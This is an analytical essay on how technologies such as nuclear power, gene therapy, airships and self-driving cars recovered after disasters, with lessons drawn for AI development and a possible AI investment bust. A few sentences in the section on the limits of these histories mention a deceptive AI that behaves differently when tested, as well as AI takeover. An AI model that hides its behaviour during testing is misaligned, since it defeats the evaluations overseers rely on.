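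On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. Its power could rise as cooling water turned to steam, and its control rods briefly increased the power when operators began to insert them. Soviet engineers had encountered similar behaviour in an accident near Leningrad in 1975, but the authorities kept that accident secret from operators elsewhere. At first Soviet officials blamed the staff at Chernobyl. In 1992 an international group of experts put much more of the blame on the design.

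About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and the authorities moved hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. Yet the Soviet Union modified its other reactors of the same type and kept using them, including the three remaining at Chernobyl, one of which ran until 2000. Italy, which hadn't had an accident, voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its plants. Engineers elsewhere could argue that their light-water reactors wouldn't fail in the same way. Economists have since tried to estimate how many more reactors would have been built without the accident.

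The Fukushima disaster in Japan is the clearest example of how much the reaction to a disaster depends on the country. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the power station's backup generators, three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave the area.

- Japan gradually shut all its remaining reactors. It had 54 before the disaster, and by the end of 2025 it had restarted 14.
- Germany closed eight reactors almost at once and the last three in 2023. It had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, then postponed the closures a few months before the disaster.
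- China stopped approving new reactors for about a year and a half. It now has roughly four times as many as it had in 2011.

All three governments had access to the same findings about the cause. China wanted much more electricity and its state could pay for it, whereas Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement.

Interest in nuclear power has since returned, partly because AI data centres need so much electricity. In May 2025 President Trump set a target of having ten large reactors under construction in the United States by 2030. Belgium repealed its phase-out law the same month. In January 2026 the company that ran Fukushima restarted a reactor for the first time since the disaster. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island is due to reopen, with Microsoft buying the power. Its owner had shut it in 2019, 40 years after the accident at the neighbouring reactor, because it was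 losing money.

Building reactors is much harder than announcing a target for them. A power company ordered Georgia's two newest reactors in 2008, and they started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. After three decades with hardly any new projects, American companies had lost many of the skilled workers and suppliers they needed.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

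Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, which he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania of a treatment intended for babies with the severe form. Researchers injected him with an adenovirus, a kind of virus that can cause colds, modified to carry a working copy of the faulty gene. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

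The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, was ineligible on the day he was treated because his blood contained too much ammonia. The researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and the consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died in related experiments. The scientist in charge had founded a company that stood to profit. In January 2000 the FDA stopped all the gene therapy trials at his institute.

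Other researchers could carry on, and some did. In April 2000 a French team reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of babies born almost without one. Within a few years, some of the treated children developed leukaemia because the virus used to deliver the gene had inserted it next to one that promotes cancer. Five of the 20 children in the French trial and a similar one in London eventually developed leukaemia, and one died. So Gelsinger's death wasn't the only reason the field recovered slowly.

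Researchers gradually moved to other vectors, the viruses that carry genes into cells. Many chose adeno-associated virus, which is smaller and usually provokes a weaker immune response. China approved a gene therapy for cancer that used an adenovirus in 2003, and Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012. In December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death, the FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness.

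In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia, some of them from the University of Pennsylvania, treated a baby boy with a gene-editing drug made for him alone. His disorder, like Gelsinger's, left him unable to clear ammonia from his blood. The doctors delivered the drug in tiny fat particles instead of a virus.

The same year, two teenagers with muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving an approved gene therapy. The manufacturer stopped all shipments in July, then resumed them within a week for patients who could still walk. In 1999, no patients yet relied on such a treatment.

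### Heritable genome editing after He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Any children they have could inherit the changes. A third edited child was born the next year. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors already had a safe way to keep fathers from passing on the virus. The edits also didn't match the natural mutation he had tried to copy, so nobody could be sure of their effects.

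In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime, as many other countries already had. In the United States, Congress has stopped the FDA from considering trials of edited embryos since 2015. An international commission concluded in 2020 that the technique wasn't ready for clinical use, but it described the conditions under which a country might allow it.

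Scientists kept improving gene-editing tools in laboratory work on embryos and in treatments for patients, whose children don't inherit the changes. By 2025 at least three American companies had formed to work towards edited babies: Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Preventive had raised $30 million and promised to establish safety before trying to produce a child. In May 2025 three organisations of scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. No further births have been publicly confirmed, but people were openly raising money again only about six years after the first births.

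### Comparing the seven

| Technology | Wait for the next serious attempt | Substitutes | Rivalry | Was the cause clear? | Who was harmed | Cost of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic cable, 1858 | Nearly 7 years | Ships; a land route through Siberia | Weak | Mostly, after an inquiry | Investors | High |
| Vanguard, 1957 | 8 weeks | The Army's rocket | Intense, with the Soviet Union | No | Nobody | Fairly low, with other rockets available |
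| Comet, 1954 | About 2½ years for a Soviet jet, 4½ for de Havilland | Propeller aeroplanes | Strong, between manufacturers | Yes, after a wrong guess | Passengers and crew | High |
| Hindenburg, 1937 | 16 months, without paying passengers | Aeroplanes, which were improving fast | Little from other airships | The fuel for the fire, but not the spark | Passengers, crew and a worker on the ground | High, and helium was unavailable |
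| Nuclear power, 1979–2011 | From under 2 years in China to almost 30 for a new American order | Coal and gas | Varied by country | Yes, though slowly for Chernobyl | Workers and neighbours, but no confirmed deaths at Three Mile Island | Very high |
| Gene therapy, 1999 | Months, though US approval for an inherited disease took 18 years | Often none | Moderate, between laboratories | Yes | One volunteer | Moderate |
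| Heritable editing, 2018 | About 6 years to new companies, with no confirmed birth | Embryo screening, for most couples | Little at first | Yes, one scientist's decision | Children who couldn't consent | Low |

Rivalry did the most to shorten the wait between a failure and the next attempt. The Vanguard team tried again without agreeing on what had gone wrong, and Boeing had a competing jet ready before de Havilland had repaired its own. This fits the race models, in which the prize remains after a failure. But rivalry did little for the people who had failed, since von Braun launched the first American satellite and Boeing won the airlines' business.

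Knowing why a technology failed mattered less than the Atlantic cable case suggests. The Zeppelin company knew that helium would make its airships less flammable but couldn't get it. The Comet's engineers thought they had dealt with the likely causes in early 1954, but another crash killed 21 people. An investigation seems to help most when the builders already have money and customers waiting for the result.

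The number of deaths is an even poorer guide to how long a technology is delayed. The three Comet accidents killed 99 people and delayed de Havilland's jet by four and a half years. Gelsinger's death and the leukaemia cases held gene therapy back for longer. Three Mile Island caused no confirmed deaths. People react differently when the victim is a healthy teenager, or when families live near the machine and never chose to use it.

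An existing substitute lets people wait, but a failed technology dies only if people expect the substitute to overtake it. Propeller aeroplanes were a good substitute for the Comet, but they didn't stop jets, because airlines could see that jets would be faster. The aeroplanes that replaced airships, by contrast, were getting better every year.

It is easier to imagine a disaster ending one AI design than ending the whole effort. Passengers still wanted to cross the Atlantic after the Hindenburg disaster in 1937, and aeroplanes came to carry them instead of airships. If language models failed badly, another kind of AI could replace them. Skilled people could also do the work, but their labour doesn't get cheaper every year, so investors would still have a reason to want machines that could do it.

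Heritable editing fits the pattern worst. New companies have appeared even though most couples have an alternative, governments face no obvious race, and nearly everyone in the field condemned the first attempt. A small laboratory and a fertility clinic can do the work, so a few determined people with private money are enough. Nuclear power is at the other extreme, because a single reactor can cost billions and needs public permission at every stage. Training a leading AI model currently costs too much for a small laboratory, but copying and running a finished one doesn't. A failure could therefore halt new training while people kept using and modifying existing models.

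### Why these histories can mislead

These seven cases were chosen for their different outcomes, so they can't be used to estimate how often technologies recover. They are also cases that people remember. People tend to stop discussing accidents that didn't change a technology's future, which makes accidents seem more influential than they are. For example, the Banqiao dam in China collapsed during a typhoon in 1975, and the resulting flood, famine and disease killed at least tens of thousands of people. China kept building dams, and few people outside the country mention Banqiao when they discuss how disasters end technologies.

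The sample also lacks the most severe failures, because no history can include one that left nobody able to write about it. People survived and kept their institutions in all seven cases, so the cases don't show how likely an AI takeover is.

People can easily credit an accident with a change that had already started. The Army was preparing Explorer 1 before Vanguard exploded, and reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island. Researchers can check for this mistake by looking at what people had planned before the accident, or by comparing countries that learned of the same accident at the same time, as with Fukushima. Neither check is perfect. For example, Germany and China differ in many ways besides energy policy, and those differences could explain why they responded differently to Fukushima.

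The entries in the table also depend on hindsight, because a decisive substitute is much harder to recognise before it has won. Someone writing in 1865 might have called the Siberian telegraph the better technology and the Atlantic cable the failure. In 1955 an analyst could reasonably have seen propeller aeroplanes as the substitute for jets, just as aeroplanes had been for airships.

Finally, none of the seven technologies could act against its makers, copy itself to another country or help engineers design its successor. Investigators could trust their test of the Comet because its cabin cracked in a water tank for the same reason as in the air. Developers can't trust tests of a deceptive AI, because it may behave differently when it is being tested. These histories are a better guide to disappointments and contained accidents, after which people choose what to do next, than to a failure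 in which the AI has plans of its own.

### Chernobyl and the Hindenburg in arguments about AI

Despite these limits, people in AI often use two of the cases to describe what might happen to their own field. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks AI will eventually cause its own Chernobyl, according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026). The heads of AI companies share this fear, according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, which cites reporting by The Economist.

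Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would get world leaders to act on AI safety. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell recounts a conversation with the chief executive of an AI company who doesn't expect governments to step in before such a disaster. The executive considers it the best case because he fears the alternative is that governments never step in.

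Others worry that the reaction would be too strong. Flash's *Σήμα κινδύνου από κορυφαίους ερευνητές για καταστροφές επιπέδου Τσέρνομπιλ*, a Greek article on the concerns of American and Chinese researchers, warns of an abrupt halt, overly harsh rules and the loss of useful applications. It recommends compulsory safety tests, outside audits and clear liability before a disaster happens. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that OpenAI's former safety lead wants frontier AI regulated like nuclear power plants, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning before each release.

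These people use the comparison differently, and the record only partly supports each of them. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments agreed on a convention that requires countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents. But notifying other countries is much easier than stopping work, which the chief executive in Russell's story would need his competitors to do. The Soviet Union, where the disaster happened, kept running the same type of reactor. Most of the countries that gave up nuclear power already had strong opposition to it.

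Chernobyl became a symbol even though other industrial disasters killed more people. A column in the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, *Каким может быть «Чернобыль» искусственного интеллекта*, suggests this was because nuclear power was young and states had built a vision of the future around it, so the explosion damaged faith in progress itself. AI companies make similarly large promises, so a disaster could do similar damage to their reputation. But a technology can survive a terrible reputation, as nuclear power did in much of the world.

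The column also mentions that the fatal test at Chernobyl took place at night because the grid had needed the reactor's electricity during the day. The plant's managers put off a safety test to keep supplying customers, then ran it with a less prepared shift. This may be a more useful comparison with AI than the explosion, because an AI company with a popular product and a close competitor would face much the same temptation to put off safety tests.

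Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Guardian that the Hindenburg fire destroyed worldwide interest in airships, that "it was a dead technology from that point on", and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment, as Futurism reports. He is right about passenger service, but the comparison leaves out the aeroplane and how few people still had a stake in large airships by 1937. Britain had withdrawn and the US Navy had lost its biggest ships, so a German company that depended on American helium was almost alone.

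AI is in a stronger position, with several rich companies and two rival superpowers behind it. Futurism mentions reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude to choose targets in the war with Iran. A government that relies on AI in wartime would find it hard to stop using it after an accident, even if the public reacted very badly. In that respect AI looks more like Vanguard than the Hindenburg. But Vanguard's failure hurt nobody, and a bad enough AI accident might change what voters would tolerate.

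The Hindenburg and the Chernobyl reactor were also each a large object in one place. Everybody could see which airship had burned, and the Soviet authorities could enclose the ruined reactor in concrete. A faulty AI model might be running in thousands of data centres by the time somebody discovered the fault, with copies on computers whose owners did not intend to delete them.

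## What earlier disappointments in AI did to later work

AI has disappointed its sponsors several times. Researchers promised computers that would translate, see or reason, the results fell short, and the sponsors spent their money on something else. These episodes are the closest precedent for a first attempt at advanced AI that merely falls short of what was promised. Nobody died in them, so they can't show how people would react to an AI catastrophe.

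The usual account includes two long AI winters, which Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates to about 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the first one never happened. The disagreement is partly about which funders to count.

### Machine translation, 1966

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated a few dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. American defence and intelligence agencies then paid for about a decade of research, hoping to read Soviet science without hiring more translators. By 1964 they had doubts and set up a committee known as ALPAC.

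According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), the committee found that the Air Force's translation office took 109 days to deliver a document by machine, mainly because people had to correct and prepare the output, while outside contractors took at least 65 days. It also found no shortage of translators. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee concluded in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

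The 1966 ALPAC report put the US government's spending on machine translation at $20 million, though Hutchins thinks only $12–13 million of that went to American research. After the report, substantial funding stopped for about twenty years, and researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in the subject.

Yet the work didn't stop. A group at the University of Texas continued until 1975 and started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. The Air Force continued to fund Systran, a translation system that grew out of the Georgetown project. ALPAC had considered only American agencies' need for translations from Russian, but the European Commission, which has to publish in many languages, bought Systran in 1976. Hutchins's *Machine Translation*, a history of the field, dates the general revival to the 1980s, with new approaches.

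### The perceptron, 1969

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was an early neural network, a system that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. His first machine had a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable connections. In 1958 the Navy, which paid for it, told reporters to expect a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical proofs about what networks with one layer of adjustable connections cannot do. For example, such a network can't switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose it adds w₁ to a total if its first input is on and w₂ if its second is, and switches on when the total exceeds a threshold t. For it to switch on with either input alone, w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t, and t can't be negative, because the network has to stay off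 when both inputs are off. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, so the network wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. Another layer removes this limit, but in 1969 researchers had no good way to train one.

Olazaran (1991) interviewed researchers and funders for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that most of the damage to neural network research came before *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book often blamed for ending it. One leading group, at the Stanford Research Institute, gave up neural networks when its money ran out in 1966, and another had also moved on. The Navy's research office typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer. Grants of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars came from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, which preferred symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers with explicit rules.

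A Navy official told Olazaran that a larger perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Rosenblatt kept working on Tobermory, a machine meant to see, hear and speak, until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* still did harm, because it provided a reason not to restore the funding that neural network research had lost. Leading symbolic researchers could cite the lack of any serious competitor as evidence for their own approach, and by the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from the main AI textbooks. The book's proofs covered only simple networks, and its pessimism about larger ones was a guess, but readers remembered the guess along with the proofs.

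### The Lighthill report, 1973

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, to review AI. He approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but not of the aim of uniting them in a general science of machine intelligence. The council had strongly signalled to him what it expected, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Haigh writes that the review's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country.

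Michie's laboratory suffered, but it is unclear how far the damage spread. American researchers also found money harder to get, but for a separate reason. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research with no direct military purpose. The ban hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote most of the memoirs. Elsewhere the field was growing. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 when Lighthill's report came out to about 3,500 five years later.

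The British government returned to funding AI in 1983 with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million, including about £200 million of public money. Ministers acted more from fear of Japanese competition than because they had changed their minds about Lighthill's arguments.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation, 1982–1992

In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason and converse. American researchers pointed to the project when they asked for public money, and in 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) launched a programme that it promised Congress would produce self-driving military vehicles, among other things.

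Meanwhile, businesses were buying expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds of rules taken from interviews. The best known, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's computer needed. Its owner, the computer maker DEC, claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

But the rules needed constant maintenance. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems by 1989, and few other companies could afford that. The systems also ran on special hardware that couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers, according to *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* in IEEE Spectrum. Investors stopped backing start-ups, and DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987.

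Japan, by contrast, ran its project for the full ten years planned. It spent more than $400 million and ended up with specialised machines that hardly anyone wanted, because ordinary computers had caught up. In 1992 it offered the software free to anyone. The fear the project caused in Washington and London had more effect than anything it built.

The money AI lost in this second slump is hard to total, but attendance at AI conferences shows how long the slump lasted. Attendance peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. AI's ideas often survived under different names. Companies, for example, kept writing rule-based programs but called them "business logic". In South Korea, meanwhile, AI funding rose steadily through the worst years.

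### How neural networks came back

Research on neural networks survived because many of the people doing it didn't depend on AI funding. Some were engineers working on pattern recognition, and others were psychologists who wanted to model the brain. David Rumelhart, who helped popularise back-propagation in 1986, worked in a psychology department. To train a network with several layers, back-propagation compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error.

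One of his co-authors was Geoffrey Hinton, who had trained in AI at the University of Edinburgh, whose laboratory Lighthill had been asked to judge. Hinton left the United States for Toronto, partly because he objected to computer scientists' role in President Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1996 a company that made cheque-reading machines began using a neural network from Bell Labs. Otherwise neural networks stayed marginal, and their supporters usually called the work machine learning because "artificial intelligence" had become an embarrassing phrase.

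In 2009 Hinton and two students took a few months to match a speech recognition system that Microsoft had been developing for more than a decade. Three years later AlexNet, a network he built with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, easily won a competition to identify the contents of photographs. AlexNet ran on graphics chips made for video games. The investment boom that followed eventually outgrew the one in expert systems.

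### Whether the winters cost much time

AlexNet would not have been possible in 1969, even with unlimited funding. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations. Running at full speed, the fastest computer of 1969 would have needed more than 400 years to do them, the fastest of 1985 about eight years, and the fastest of 1997 less than a week, though that one belonged to an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which researchers collected from the web in the late 2000s.

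For most of the period, the field lacked the necessary equipment and data, so the funding cuts made little difference to when large neural networks could work. The cuts probably delayed them by a few years near the end, when suitable chips were cheap but few people were trying to build them. They may have caused longer delays for ideas that didn't need a big computer. For example, Paul Werbos proposed training neural networks by back-propagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but the method took another 12 years to catch on.

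The AI winters redirected AI more than they delayed it. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in symbolic AI made room for other approaches, including robots modelled on insects and programs that reason with probabilities. IBM's researchers had already turned speech recognition into a statistical problem, in work the company didn't call AI. If symbolic AI had stayed dominant and well funded, it might have kept such people out for longer. This is a reason to pursue several approaches at once, though doing so only helps if somebody keeps funding the less popular ones.

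### Self-driving cars

Work on self-driving cars continued after DARPA cancelled its vehicle. Some of the project's money had gone to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and engineers from that university later helped to start Google's self-driving car project, now a separate company called Waymo. Unlike the AI winters, self-driving cars also provide an example of AI hurting and killing people while several companies were competing to sell the same product.

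On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software repeatedly reclassified her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber stopped its tests, resumed them on a small scale nine months later, and raised $1 billion for the project in 2019. It gave up the project in December 2020, when the company was losing money and the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for its rides.

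The second accident killed no one but did more harm to the company involved. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first accounts to officials left out that its driverless taxi had dragged a pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, the chief executive resigned, and the company eventually admitted to filing a false report. Cruise had resumed some testing by December 2024, when General Motors stopped funding its taxis after spending more than $10 billion. General Motors blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition. It kept many of the engineers to work on driver-assistance systems.

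Waymo continued throughout. It was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, seven months after the Cruise accident, and more than 400,000 by February 2026, when it raised $16 billion. By its own comparison, its cars have about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers do on the same roads. In December 2025, however, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the following month one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo kept its cars on the road both times. Uber, which no longer builds self-driving cars, now sells rides in Waymo's cars.

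Neither accident stopped the development of self-driving cars. In both cases the accident set back the company's own program, and a lack of money then ended it. Other companies gave up even though their cars had hurt nobody. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 because they no longer expected a profit soon enough. Alphabet, which owns both Google and Waymo, could use its advertising income to cover years of losses at Waymo. A careful developer with patient owners can evidently outlast its rivals' failures. But regulators could suspend just one company's permits because they knew which company's car had hit someone, and because a taxi is harmless once it is parked. If every company had been using the same faulty software, regulators might have treated the whole industry the same way.

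### A financial bust today

An AI company's financial failure could now be much larger than those of the past. In 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $400 billion on data centres and other equipment, most of it related to AI. OpenAI, the best-known company selling AI itself, had revenue of about $13 billion, more than three times as much as in 2024. Both spending and revenue have risen considerably since. The largest technology companies used to pay for equipment out of profits, but in 2025 they and the software company Oracle issued about $121 billion of bonds, according to Bank of America, more than four times their yearly average over the previous five years.

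Dean Baker, an American economist who warned about the housing bubble before 2008, thinks AI shares are in a bubble too. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash as severe as the one in 2000 would cost American households about $20 trillion. Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add no more than about 0.7% to American productivity over ten years, which would not come close to justifying the present spending.

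Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, disagreed in October 2025. He expected much larger productivity gains and noted that AI investment was still below 1% of American output, compared with 2–5% at the height of earlier booms such as railways. That comparison becomes less reassuring as spending grows. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, Gopinath's successor at the Fund, took a middle position the same month. He thought a bust was possible but unlikely to bring down the banks because companies had borrowed relatively little, an argument that weakens as they borrow more.

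These economists disagree mainly about how soon AI will earn enough to pay for its equipment. A bust wouldn't prove that the technology had failed. Internet shares collapsed after 2000, but people used the internet more every year. Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money by paying too much or borrowing for too short a time.

### What would outlast a crash

- **Chips:** They would keep working under new owners, but not for long. Companies usually expect five or six years of use from them, and some investors think the real figure is two or three. After the crash of 2000, by contrast, unused optical fibre stayed in the ground until somebody needed it.
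- **Data centres:** The buildings and their grid connections last for decades. Half-finished ones might stay that way.
- **Methods:** Anyone can read the published papers. The leading companies no longer publish many of the details, though, so some of what they know would survive only in files that a bankruptcy court might sell or lose.
- **Downloadable models:** A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a cheap drive. Nobody could withdraw it. It would slowly go out of date unless someone paid to train it further.
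- **Staff:** Former employees would keep their skills and could join other companies. Their teams would break up, and students would choose other careers, as they did in the 1990s.

A crash would therefore hit the largest new training projects hardest. Suppose a developer's budget fell by three-quarters and stayed there. If a dollar bought 40% more computing each year, the developer would need about four years to afford the same computing power. If better methods also made each calculation three times as effective every year, roughly the rate Epoch AI has estimated for language models, it could match its earlier results in only one year. The one-year figure is optimistic, because a poorer industry would do less of the research that produces better methods. A delay of one to four years is still much shorter than the winter after expert systems.

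Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was vulnerable to the decisions of a few officials. The research was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, it needed very expensive computers, and it had produced little that anyone would buy. The first two are true again of the most advanced models. The third no longer holds, since hundreds of millions of people use AI and many pay for it. Armies also want it, and the Chinese government would have a reason to spend more if it saw American companies in trouble.

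In the 1970s a funder who lost interest could stop a project completely. An AI bust today would leave behind working products, customers and many cheap second-hand chips. Universities and small companies that can't afford such chips now might buy some, and their researchers would be freer to try something other than a larger language model.

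## Statistical studies of accidents and failed projects

The history of a single technology can't show what would have happened without its accident, so economists try to estimate this by comparing countries, firms or people that a failure affected with similar ones that it affected less. If the two groups followed similar trends before the failure and diverged afterwards, the failure is a plausible cause. According to *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016), only a handful of statistical studies had examined how accidents affect nuclear policy. AI has had too few serious accidents for this kind of study. The closest evidence comes from studies of reactors, hospital scanners, experimental drugs, and people who kept trying after they failed.

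### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary draft, covers the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear power station. In 1985, 15 of them were democracies, with 294 of the world's 363 reactors. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the average democracy added about 0.7 fewer reactors a year than before, while the average for the other countries hardly changed. When the researchers adjusted for differences in wealth, or for each country's long-term trend, growth slowed in both groups, by 1.0 to 1.2 reactors a year in democracies and by about 0.3 in the other countries.

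Makarin and colleagues think coal, oil and gas interests used the public's fear to turn politicians against nuclear power, a competitor. They studied 381 American fossil fuel companies that had donated to election campaigns. Relative to other firms' donations, these companies' donations rose by about 40% from just before Chernobyl to the 1986 election cycle, and by about 145% after Fukushima. Before Chernobyl, this money didn't make members of Congress more likely to vote against nuclear power. Afterwards it was associated with more anti-nuclear votes, mainly on closely contested bills. However, the rise in donations after Chernobyl is statistically weak, and came mostly from more companies donating rather than from larger donations.

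In Britain, miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. From 1987 these MPs made many more speeches against nuclear power, but MPs sponsored by other unions did not. The miners' MPs didn't talk more about hospitals or clean water, so a general worry about health probably doesn't explain the change.

*The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that Swedish voters in places with more Chernobyl fallout were more likely to vote for the Green Party, even after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power.

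The reaction also caused harm. Democracies still needed electricity, so they kept old reactors running past their planned retirement. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to reactors elsewhere, and older reactors have more incidents. Power companies also burned more fossil fuel than they would have with more reactors. To estimate the harm from that pollution, the researchers multiplied a slowdown of 0.301 reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives 389 fewer reactors. They calculated that each reactor would have saved about 816,000 years of life through cleaner air, and all of them together roughly 318 million.

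Makarin and colleagues warn against taking this total literally. Their pollution data start only in 2001, and they could not estimate how many meltdowns the unbuilt reactors might have had. The calculation also assumes that countries would have kept building at their earlier pace for almost four decades. The same multiplication with the study's other two worldwide estimates of the slowdown gives roughly 790 and 880 unbuilt reactors, while only about 440 reactors are running today.

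It is also unclear how much of the slowdown Chernobyl caused. The study counts reactors in operation, and long before the accident companies had ordered most of those due to start up in the late 1980s. American orders had collapsed by 1978. An earlier version, Qian's *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), partly answers this by attributing the slowdown to democracies' longer construction delays, which could begin right after the accident. But the main comparison is between the years before and after 1986, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed around then, such as the sharp fall in oil prices that year.

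*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) estimates that the United States has about 200 fewer reactors than it would have had without the Three Mile Island accident. It compares the country with a stand-in built from other countries' data, a method called synthetic control. Makarin and colleagues attribute a similar loss, 173 American reactors, to Chernobyl. The two accidents can't each have prevented the same reactors, and about 40% of American cancellations came before either accident. Poberejsky and Gex reply that Three Mile Island made things much worse. Companies abandoned 32 reactors already under construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.

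The difference between countries is better supported than any of these totals. But politics may not explain all of it, because the democracies were mostly rich countries where electricity demand was growing slowly.

### Scanners that gave patients too much radiation

A smaller scare, over radiation overdoses from CT scanners, encouraged inventors. These machines combine X-rays from many angles into a detailed picture. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had set its scanners wrongly and given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. Other overdoses came to light, and news coverage rose sharply in 2010.

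*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared two groups of patents for diagnostic devices that use radiation. One group covered ways to shield patients, control the dose or detect faults, and the other covered the devices' remaining features. After the scare, patents in the safety group rose by more than 100% relative to the others.

That figure could be too high if the scare also discouraged the other inventions. Galasso and Luo acknowledge this, but they still found an increase with comparison groups that the scare was less likely to have affected. Manufacturers also submitted more new radiation devices to the FDA, relative to other kinds of device, and that increase came from products that emphasised safety.

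Some of the improvements were easy, such as alerts that warn the operator about a high dose. Others required manufacturers to return to an image construction method they had abandoned long before. It is slower and produces poorer images than the method that had dominated for 30 years, but it needs far less radiation. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, an entrenched design is hard to displace, but here a scare led manufacturers to revive an abandoned one.

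Doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans after 2010, yet hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. Companies responded whether or not they had been involved in the accidents. New companies entered the market, but the largest manufacturers increased their share of the inventions.

Galasso and Luo attribute this to changes in what buyers want. When people become more afraid of a product, they will pay more for a safe version and less for a risky one. Total invention rises if engineers have plenty of unused ways to make the product safer. It falls if the product is already about as safe as current science allows, because more safety research would achieve little.

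Companies may have added safety features to satisfy the FDA as well as buyers. Galasso and Luo's *Online Appendices* (2020) show that the FDA's approval times for radiation devices rose substantially after the scare, compared with those for other devices.

Other medical scares have had different results. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that suppliers of plastics for medical implants restricted supplies when they faced a greater risk of lawsuits, and that invention of new implants fell sharply. They also cite Ball and colleagues, who found that recalls of medical devices reduced innovation at the company responsible and increased it at rivals, and Krieger and colleagues, who found the reverse for drugs that companies had withdrawn from sale.

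### When a competitor's drug fails

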